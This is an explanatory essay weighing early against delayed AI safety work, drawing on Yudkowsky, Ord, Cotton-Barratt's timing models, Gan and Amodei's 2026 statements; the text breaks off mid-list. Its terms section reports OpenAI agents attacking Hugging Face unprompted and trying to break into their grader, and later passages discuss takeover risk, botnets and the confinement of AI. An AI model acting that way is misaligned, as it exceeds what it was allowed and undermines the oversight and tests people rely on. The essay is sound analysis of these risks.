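# Starting Early on Safe AI Design: Does Urgency Help, or Does It Speed Up a Race?

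## The question and the terms it is argued in

Safety-oriented design means building an AI system from the start so that harmful behaviour is unlikely, instead of adding safeguards afterwards. People who favour it disagree about when the work should start.

The disagreement comes from a dilemma facing anyone who thinks dangerous AI may be coming. They can act now by warning governments, raising money, recruiting researchers, or perhaps founding a company, but all of this draws attention to the technology and may bring it sooner. Or they can wait until they know more about the systems that worry them, and risk having only two years for work that needs ten. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the version faced by someone who could build the technology. He argues that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to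 authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless.

### Two meanings of "starting early"

"Starting early" can mean doing safety research early, or it can mean building AI early in order to build it safely. A university group that works out on paper how to stop a machine from resisting its off switch is doing early research. The group needs few computers and has no product to sell. A company that buys chips and trains the strongest model it can, so that careful people hold the lead, is building early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord weighed the considerations that make work on reducing existential risk worth more at some times than at others. The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is instead about when AI far beyond human ability should arrive.

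An argument for early research does not establish the case for early building. For example, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) argues for studying the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most mental work, before anyone knows whether it will exist. Its reasoning is that an AGI nobody could control could be catastrophic, and that it is sensible to take precautions even against unlikely catastrophes, just as a city might construct earthquake-safe buildings although an earthquake is improbable.

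That works well for research. But strengthening a city's buildings does not make an earthquake come sooner, whereas the arrival of AGI depends on what developers do. A company that builds advanced AI as a precaution may add to the hazard it wants to guard against. Justifying such a company requires further premises: that others would build the technology at about the same time anyway, that the company will be safer than they are, that its arrival won't make them hurry, and that working on the strongest systems gives it knowledge or influence it could not get from outside. These may all be true, but none of them follows from the claim that safety takes a long time to develop.

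The one serious attempt to link safety research to building powerful models is the argument that useful research may need such models to work on. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, somebody has to build strong models before the best safety research can begin, but that doesn't mean the researchers must build them. Amodei's own plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, so that people who don't build the models can examine them and the way companies train them.

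### How developers make a model

Developers train a modern model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network reads text and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right answers slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of words gives the network a great deal of knowledge and skill, but no settled habit of being helpful or of refusing anything. In the second stage, developers train it towards the behaviour they want. They show it examples of good answers, and they also have it produce its own answers, which people or other models score. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. In programming, the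 score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

"Design" here therefore means choosing the data, the examples and what to reward. This is indirect and can fail, because an answer can score well without being what the developer wanted.

Developers can also add safeguards to a finished model, such as screening, which blocks some of the model's actions without changing the model itself. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a September 2026 Reuters story carried by KSL, describes how Anthropic screens the actions of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. On the company's main internal platform, a check precedes every action. In August, these checks produced more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

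### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Decades before the word came into use, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a system that lacked it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory that runs perfectly but has been programmed with the wrong goal, maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

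Capabilities are what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want. The factory's output is a capability. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the program that graded them. Their skill at breaking in was a capability, and using it on those targets was a failure of alignment. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. We also shouldn't expect AI systems to become aligned just because they become more capable. Everitt and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

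Safety work and capabilities work overlap more than their definitions suggest. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell, an effect known as capability spillover. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful to businesses. This overlap complicated Anthropic's measurement of how much computing power it devoted to safety. KSL reported that the share was about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it had counted work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally.

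A frontier developer is an organisation that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including senior staff from all four, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI research.

A race is competition in which the advantage of finishing first is so large that developers give up safety for speed. Two companies that each finish their safety tests before launching a chatbot are only competing, but they are racing if one skips its tests because the other is about to launch. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. In a personal comment beside the statement, Leo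 Gao of OpenAI called the situation a "deadly race" that no single participant is willing to leave. This is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but the statement has no figures on how much safety anyone has given up. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", which means something close to the opposite, a rivalry in which companies try to outdo one another on safety.

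A follower is a project that starts after an earlier one and resembles it in aim or design. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, was a follower of OpenAI and released a chatbot the same year. A careful entrant is a developer that joins the competition because it expects to be safer than those already in it. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, is the standard example, and it was a follower too. The word "careful" refers only to the developer's expectation when it enters, and it may or may not turn out to be safer.

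### Four views, and the facts that divide them

There are four main positions on starting early:

- Safety research should begin before the dangerous systems exist, because it takes a long time and because many similar projects will follow the first ones.
- Much of the work should wait until people know what the systems look like, because early work may aim at the wrong target and early choices can be hard to undo.
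- Careful developers should build first, because somebody will build the technology anyway and those at the frontier can study the strongest models and set the standard for the rest.
- Urgency feeds races, because warnings about powerful AI, and the companies founded in response to them, attract money and rivals and leave everyone with less time.

People mix these positions. Amodei is a careful builder who thinks that slowing down was pointless in 2023 and necessary in 2026. Someone can also favour early research and oppose every company founded in its name. Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give to people whom faster medical progress might save, but much of it depends on four questions of fact.

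Careful builders and those who fear that urgency speeds up races disagree mostly about how other developers respond when a careful one enters. If the others would have gone just as fast without it, its entry adds a safer competitor and does little harm. If they speed up in response, everyone's safety may fall, including the entrant's own, since it now has to keep pace with them.

The hope that early projects set a pattern for later ones depends on followers copying safety practices, and they may well copy selectively. A rival has much more reason to copy a training method that customers like than a test that delays a launch by a month. When Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, he also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, so he does not seem to be relying on Anthropic's example alone.

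One question is whether early research will carry over to the systems that eventually arrive. Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2018 that "we can only guess at the technology, algorithms, and structure" of a future AGI. Much of the theory they surveyed concerned idealised agents, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner, rather than the large language models that now lead the field. They also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers whose median date for AI that does every task better than human workers was 2061, about four decades away. But some problems may not depend much on how a machine works inside. Everitt and colleagues thought they could already make several abstract observations, including that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources.

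A premature commitment is a choice of design, rule or promise that is hard to undo and is made before the facts that should decide it are known. Some kinds are much harder to undo than others. A researcher whose theory leads nowhere loses a few years. A company that has raised billions on the promise of staying at the frontier cannot easily stop when its founders change their minds. A law that defines dangerous AI by some technical measure can stay in force long after that measure has stopped indicating danger. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for research papers than for companies and laws.

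### From 1960 to December 2026

The question dates back to at least 1960, when Wiener argued that people's understanding of their machines must keep pace with the machines' performance. He called it naive to assume that the faster we rush to use new powers, the better. Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

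As of December 2026, no AI system designs its successors without people, but AI does a large and growing part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 its models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later they could complete tasks that take twelve hours. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own systems. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, though KSL reported that it worked fully autonomously in none of it. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the same division of labour across the industry, with agents writing code and running experiments while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI is still weak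 at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had recent frontier models try to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, though the test was an early version and covered only one technique.

Amodei says that AI progress began to accelerate drastically in roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. AISI warns that such acceleration could outpace the ability to assess risks and to develop and test protections. Safety research may speed up as well, which would reduce the disadvantage of leaving some of it until later. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed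 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

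## The case for designing for safety before the systems exist

The argument for starting safety research early is older than the AI agents that now do some of that research, and its supporters give different reasons for it. Some think safety has to go into a design from the beginning. Others worry that the projects after the first one may copy its faults or be run with less care. Still others argue that nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, and a plan that takes thirty years to work is no use if they arrive in ten. These reasons support different kinds of early work, and some of them support less technical research than one might expect.

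### Safety as part of the design

The best-known version of the design argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He used "Friendly AI" to mean a system whose goals are good for people, and wrote that it is "not a module you can instantly invent" when it is needed and then bolt on to a finished design.

Yudkowsky argued that researchers had made neural networks powerful through decades of small improvements without thinking about long-term safety. Users could not see how the resulting networks reached their decisions, and nobody could easily make the networks transparent afterwards. Evolutionary programming, which breeds computer programs by random variation and selection, produced programs that mostly did what their makers asked in the situations they had tested, but might do something else as well. He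 compared this to the Y2K problem, which was very expensive to fix because programmers had not foreseen what later systems would require. His nightmare was that the field would have mature, powerful, public techniques that combine into an unsafe AI, but no way to build a safe one without redoing thirty years of work.

Part of this came true, since neural networks became the dominant approach and remain hard to interpret. But developers now add much of the safety late, through the second stage of training and screening. The starting point may also be better than Yudkowsky feared. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility that the current kind of AI is unusually safe. Models that learn from human text come to understand human values well, which makes them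 easier to train to act on those values than a system that had only learned to win strategy games. If that is right, an early design choice mattered about as much as he expected, but developers didn't make it for safety reasons.

Yudkowsky also considered the objection that, even if the problem is important, people who attack it now will simply fail or will produce "anti-science instead of science". He took this worry seriously, but answered that the necessary knowledge seemed to exist already, scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and several other fields, with no curriculum to bring it together. He also cited the "ten-year rule", according to which nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart, for example, began composing symphonies at four and took another thirteen years to compose outstanding ones. People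 who are going to make progress on the problem therefore have to start training years before anyone urgently needs them.

This is a much better argument for training people early than for settling on a design early. It also led Yudkowsky to oppose a crash programme. He wrote that if a large foundation offered a hundred million dollars for research on Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to seem relevant, and the likely result would be a mess of false solutions. He wanted multi-year grants for young researchers who had become interested on their own.

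His last reply to the objection is weaker. He pointed out that we may need to solve a problem even when we can't make progress on it, and concluded that people should get out of that position as fast as possible. The first point is true, but needing an answer doesn't give anyone a way to find it, and his evidence that progress was possible in 2008 was mostly his own impression that the necessary pieces existed.

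### The projects that come second

Other developers will follow the first one to build a powerful AI system. If they copy its design, they copy both its mistakes and its safety features, and a hidden flaw in one training method ends up in a dozen systems. Safety work on the first design would then improve the copies too. That work has to happen early, because once a dozen companies have built products around a method, each has its own reasons not to change it. Yudkowsky described a hopeful version of this copying, in which most developers don't want to build dangerous AI and will "learn from each other's successes and repeat them".

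If the teams that follow are less careful, one team's caution only delays the danger. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) make this argument in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, in reply to the suggestion that people could safely confine a dangerous AI, for example by denying it internet access. They doubt that human guards could hold something much cleverer than themselves. Even if one team managed it, they write, other teams would probably be close behind and "may not be as cautious", and governments might favour speed over safety so that their nation would be the first with such an advantage.

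In a made-up example, the first project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, nine followers have a 5% chance each, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe is about 38%. Making the first project perfectly safe lowers this only to about 37%, while reducing each follower's chance to 1% lowers it to about 10%. If followers are careless, then, perfecting the leader's system achieves very little, and the useful work is developing methods so cheap and convenient that even developers with little interest in safety will adopt them. Those methods have to be ready before the followers arrive, which may be soon. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

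The two readings recommend different work, and which is closer to the truth depends on what developers have copied from one another and how suddenly AI improves. Yudkowsky thought AI would most likely improve in a sharp jump, after which the first system to pass some threshold would decide the outcome for everyone. In that case later developers hardly matter, and only one project has to get the design right, but on the first try. If progress is gradual, it may be enough for most developers to be careful, provided no single bad system can cause a global catastrophe. If one can, every project has to be safe, which he considered hopeless and compared to dealing cards from a deck and hoping never to turn up the ace of clubs.

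Muehlhauser and Bostrom also answer people who think it is too early to work on the problem. They say that economic incentives favour speed over safety, and that scientific curiosity can do the same. They quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the atomic bomb, as saying that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and argue about what to do with it afterwards. These pressures explain why safety work will be too scarce without a special effort, but they don't show that work done decades ahead will be any good. For that, Muehlhauser and Bostrom list questions that people could already study. Some are strategic, such as which technologies raise the risk and whether economic models can predict AI's effects. Others are technical, such as how to work out a consistent set of goals from inconsistent human behaviour. They also recommend raising awareness to attract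 money and people, which is the part of their programme that worries those who think urgency encourages races.

### Ord on early and late work

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asks when different kinds of work on existential risk are best done, a question that Muehlhauser and Bostrom pass over. The essay covers all existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

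He begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. His example is somebody who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the most important risk, or that another part of AI mattered more than hers. Mainstream researchers might have done the work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to predict this, but starting so early exposed her to bad luck. Other things being equal, an hour of work against a risk is worth more the later it comes.

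Ord then gives four reasons why other things are not equal:

- Course setting means finding out whether people are working on the right thing and redirecting them if they aren't. A correction saves more wasted effort the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and political influence, all of which are more useful to somebody who has many years left to use them.
- Growth means turning labour now into more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and he thinks an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work.
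- Serial depth is the number of steps that people must do one after another. Builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper before the first is up, however many of them there are, and some research may be like that.

Of these, only serial depth directly favours doing the technical research early, and it's the one he is least sure about. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, so they don't show that anyone needs to start decades ahead. He also has a reservation about growth, because a movement that expands as fast as it can may change its values or collapse.

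In 2014, experts in surveys gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050, so Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away. At that distance, he found it "quite plausible" that doing specific research immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later. He found it equally plausible that labour spent on producing growth or pointing people in a better direction would produce ten times as much value. He advised spending the next decade mostly on building up people, money and understanding, and leaving most of the research on specific risks until after that. His tenfold figures are guesses, and he said that quantitative models might improve on the essay.

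He made exceptions for early technical research that might show whether a risk is real, give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, or keep a movement going, since people lose interest in something that stays abstract for years. But in each case the research is valuable because it helps with growth or course setting. On this view, an early result that nobody uses in a real system could still be a success if it brought ten good researchers into the field.

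### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, agreed with much of Ord's argument. But Ord had compared research now with research later, and Cotton-Barratt thought this overlooked the possibility that dangerous AI arrives before the later research can be done. Only people working in 2015 could do anything about a risk that arrived in 2025, whereas many people will be able to work on one that arrives in 2070.

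To work out how much this matters, he split the future in two. S is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AGI arrives soon, within 20 years. L is the same problem if it arrives later, 20 to 70 years out. He left out the chance that it arrives after that or never, because current work would then be less important. The value of a small amount of extra work on a problem X is

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

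where p(X) is the probability that people will face that problem and m(X) is the probability that the extra work solves it.

The value of one more unit of work is hard to estimate because nobody knows how difficult these problems are. If solving one might take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years of researchers' labour, and each seems about equally likely, then increasing the total from 10 to 100 raises the chance of success by as much as increasing it from 100 to 1,000, although the second increase takes ten times as much labour. The chance of success therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of x, the total work done before the deadline. The slope of a logarithm is proportional to 1/x, so the value of one more unit of work is too. An extra researcher-year does ten times as much good on a problem that will receive 100 of them as on one that will receive 1,000.

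Cotton-Barratt's first model puts this together:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

Here r(X) is the total past and future work, weighted by relevance, that problem X will receive before anyone needs the answer. The factor n(X), Ord's nearsightedness, is how relevant an extra unit of work done today is to problem X. A ratio above 1 favours work on the soon problem. Cotton-Barratt got his numbers by asking researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked.

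| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | The chance of AI coming soon with the chance of it coming later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | The relevance of today's work to the soon problem and to the later one | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | All the work the later problem will get with all the work the soon one will get | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
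| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done on the later problem with work already done on the soon one | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. The researchers typically thought AI was four or five times as likely to come later as to come soon, but that the later problem would get ten times as much attention. An extra hour of work was therefore still about three times as valuable if spent on the sooner problem.

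This assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do in future, which Cotton-Barratt thought was wrong. In his second model, at the other extreme, all future work grows out of past work at a steady exponential rate. If someone raises the total so far by 1%, it stays 1% higher than it would have been for as long as the growth continues. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is a hundred researcher-years or a million. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on the date of the deadline or the size of the future effort.

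What remains is how easily someone can produce that 1%, which depends on h(X), the work already done on problem X. Suppose 10 researcher-years have gone into the soon problem and 30 into the later one. One more year is a 10% increase for the first but only about a 3% increase for the second. The formula becomes

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

and the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem comes out about half again as valuable.

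The models disagree because they treat the people who will eventually work on the later problem differently. In the first, their large number is a reason to leave the problem to them, but in the second, they join partly because of the early worker, so their number doesn't count against the early work. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The growth model probably overstates the value of early work on the later problem, since it assumes that a field keeps growing exponentially until the deadline.

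The estimates are few, with eight for one ratio and five for each of the others. They all come from one institute and disagree widely. In the first model, the lowest figures for all three ratios give 0.12 and the highest give 153. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion, and he was "hesitant to take their output at face value". The result also depends heavily on the logarithm. If the value of extra work fell with the square root of the total rather than the total itself, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the first model's answer to about 1.0, which favours neither side.

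His conclusions were fairly modest. He found that work on soon and later scenarios was of similar value, in that neither was better by several orders of magnitude, and that work on the later problem was useful mainly for attracting more work. He also thought people were perhaps neglecting the soon problem because they didn't want to look foolish. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will very probably look foolish at the end.

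### The estimates with eleven years of hindsight

Cotton-Barratt's "soon" covers 2015 to 2035, so about nine years remain. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, mentions a February article in *Nature* arguing that the best current systems count as AGI. He would set the bar somewhat higher, but agrees that the question is debatable. If the article is right, the "soon" scenario has already happened.

Forecasts for more demanding thresholds also point to a much larger p(S) than the 2015 estimates. The median ratio of 0.22 amounts to an 18% chance of AI arriving soon, given that it arrives within 70 years. Ord's current median date for "transformative AI" is 2038. He uses the term for AI that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters Ord discusses, gives a 63% chance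 that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of the next American presidential term in January 2033. Both forecasts predate most of the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026.

This is enough to settle the disagreement between the two models, if the other medians were about right. The second model favours the soon problem whenever p(S)/p(L) is above one third, which means p(S) is above 25%. Ord's figures suggest roughly even odds between the two periods, in which case the first model favours the soon problem by a factor of about 15 and the second by about 3. Kokotajlo's figures give even higher factors. So on what people know now, the researchers of 2015 should have put more of their effort into preparing for AI by 2035. That doesn't make their estimates unreasonable, since surveys at the time had medians between 2040 and 2061.

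It's less clear that they should have done more technical research. Ord points out that nine years before his essay there were no large language models, and no transformers, the type of neural network on which these models run. Somebody who correctly guessed in 2015 that AI would come soon still had to guess what it would look like. The models don't capture this difficulty, because they include nearsightedness only as a ratio. If research in 2015 was a tenth as relevant as the same research today for both problems, n(S)/n(L) would not change. Cotton-Barratt's arithmetic helps to choose which deadline to prepare for, but not whether to prepare by doing research or by recruiting and training people to do it once the systems appeared. Ord's 2014 advice on that choice has held up better than his dates.

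The factor of 10 for r(L)/r(S) also looks doubtful now. The researchers assumed that a later deadline would leave time for far more work, but a great deal of safety work seems to be done as the technology arrives, when companies hire large teams and set AI agents to work on the problem. If most of the work happens in the last few years before the deadline in either case, the two totals would be much closer. With a ratio of 1, the first model's original answer of 3.3 would fall to 0.33, in favour of the later problem. With even odds between the periods, it would be 1.5, still slightly in favour of the soon problem.

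Ord gives two examples of growth from his own experience. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, a charity that Ord and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, has more than 10,000 members. Ord picked these successes and was involved in them, so they show that growth can produce results within about a decade, but not how often it does.

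### Working for short or long timelines now

Ord no longer argues from a single expected date. In *Broad Timelines* he says that nobody should plan around either short or long timelines, because experts disagree so much and many of them are individually so uncertain. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule it out within nine months.

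He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for an early arrival, since that is when the world would be least ready. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a common argument for doing so, which is that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. This is persuasive for safety research and contingency plans, but less so for preparation that might bring the technology forward, because preparing too much could then add to the danger.

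Ord suspects, however, that people who already work on AI risk make the opposite mistake, and may have gone beyond hedging against short timelines to betting on them. In his example, a book takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. His essay adds that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for these considerations. He objects to everyone making the same bet, and told Wiblin that the solution is for different people to specialise in different horizons.

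This is a change of emphasis from 2014, when he wanted most direct research to wait. He still argues for founding fields and training people, but now in case AI comes late, and he wants others to work directly on the possibility that it comes soon.

Forethought's note compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. Forethought accepts the reasons people often give for expecting the most leverage from the earliest date: less time means fewer people working on the problem and a higher risk of AI seizing control. But it also gives reasons that favor later dates. The community concerned with AI risk has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, which would make it two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and it would understand the problem better. Preventing an AI takeover is also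 worth more if the world would otherwise do well.

To estimate that last effect, two people at Forethought separately multiplied four probabilities for 2027, 2035 and 2045: that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values get power, and that those people don't go badly wrong afterwards. One got 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and the other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The first person's estimates are about three to five times higher, but both people rate 2035 best, roughly 30 to 50% above 2027. So if a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world, working for the 2027 world makes sense only if the cut there would be at least 1.3 to 1.5 points.

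The note concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately probably clear that bar, since skilled people are scarce on a short timeline. Funders probably don't, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, and they should aim closer to 2035. Work on making the future go well after a takeover has been avoided should aim later still, at ten years or more. The numbers behind this are weak even for this subject. The estimators call several of them "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first on another day.

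Developers can't focus on one AGI timeline the way individual researchers can, because they have to be ready whenever the systems arrive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore calls for an "anytime" approach, in which developers have a set of safety measures they could put in place if AGI turned out to be only a few years away. This favours research that applies to current systems, even though a better solution may come along if there's time.

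Ord and Cotton-Barratt both treat safety as something people need by a certain date. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops that simplification in a model of a single developer during the period when AI takes over AI research. In his model, danger builds up month by month. Later safety research may be more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date, which is close to Ord's point about nearsightedness. But later research does nothing about the dangers that came before it.

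His main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements as inputs. Without protection, the strongest model's monthly risk of catastrophe is 57 times the permitted maximum, so safety knowledge has to halve the risk nearly six times. With every computer working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and together they take about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of delay before a rival catches up. If safety research is only 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the halvings alone take all 30 months.

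Gan finds that doing the safety work first sacrifices less than it seems to, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. In the scenario, it doubles every six months, so a developer that spends the first year entirely on safety can then follow the original development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half. One version of this policy has an 8% chance of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and the model includes the rival only as a fixed deadline. The policy also relies on lessons from weak models continuing to protect much stronger ones. The faster those lessons go out of date, the more productive the early research has to be.

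## The case for waiting, and the cost of committing too soon

Anyone who works on the safety of a system that doesn't exist yet has to guess what it will be like, which is the problem Ord calls nearsightedness. They also get no feedback without a working model to test, so they may spend five years refining a safety method that a week of testing could have shown to fail. Hiring more people doesn't solve this, because they would produce more untested theory.

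People who favour waiting can still support training researchers early, as Ord did in 2014. But they want to postpone specific work, such as a safety method for one kind of AI or a law containing a technical definition, until someone can check it against the AI systems it applies to.

### Amodei on a pause in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. In September 2026 Amodei dismissed the idea, asking what people would have done with the extra time when the models were too weak to learn much from.

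He thinks the question has a good answer now. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and they spent it on alignment. He also sees less time left, and worried after the attack on Hugging Face that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that includes speed limits.

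On this argument, the value of a month's delay depends on how much developers can learn during it. Supporters of waiting can add that the total amount of delay available may be limited. A six-month pause in 2023 that achieved nothing could have made governments and companies less willing to slow down in 2026.

The reply to the case for waiting is that plenty of useful work in 2023 didn't need better models. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who lists what he would do if AI development were slower. Some items need strong models, such as detailed investigations of individual incidents. But Thomas also wants independent auditors with a lot of practice, better ways of governing very powerful AI, and better preparation for biological threats. He was writing about 2026, but people could have started on these three in 2023.

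Some of Anthropic's present difficulties seem to result from a late start on this kind of work. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for the outside reviews it wants of its own risk reports. When it rewrote the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) also cited a report on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in which the research organisation RAND considered its highest standard of protection "currently not possible". Setting up a reviewing organisation or designing a more secure data centre doesn't require a model that can deceive anyone.

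Not everyone in 2023 thought the models were useless for research. That July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) listed reasons for optimism, including that researchers could study many alignment problems by experimenting on existing models.

All this is a good argument that people should have done more in 2023, but a weaker one for a pause. People could have founded auditing organisations while model training continued. A pause would have helped most with work that takes years no matter how many people do it, and six months is a small part of that time. Researchers would also have spent those six months with models like GPT-4. Extra time is more useful now because current models misbehave in ways worth studying.

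How much the lost time matters depends on how much time safety work needs. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he doubts that anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. If he's right, the year or two that Amodei hopes for won't be enough, and the time lost before 2026 is harder to dismiss.

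### Leaving the work to AI

Another reason to wait is that AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. Suppose that in 2028 they can do in a month what takes a human team ten years. A team that spends the preceding ten years on the problem will have saved one month. It would have done better to work on something the machines can't do, or on making sure that people can trust the machines' results.

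OpenAI's 2023 plan centred on this idea. OpenAI wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Even under this plan, people would still have to solve a smaller alignment problem first, in three stages. OpenAI had to find a training method that would work on tasks too hard for people to judge, for example by having AI systems help with the judging. It then had to check the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it had to test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its methods caught them.

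The weak point is timing. An AI that can do alignment research well can probably do capabilities research well too, in which case the help may arrive only when the danger does. Anthropic treats the automation of research as a danger threshold in its own policy, and counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
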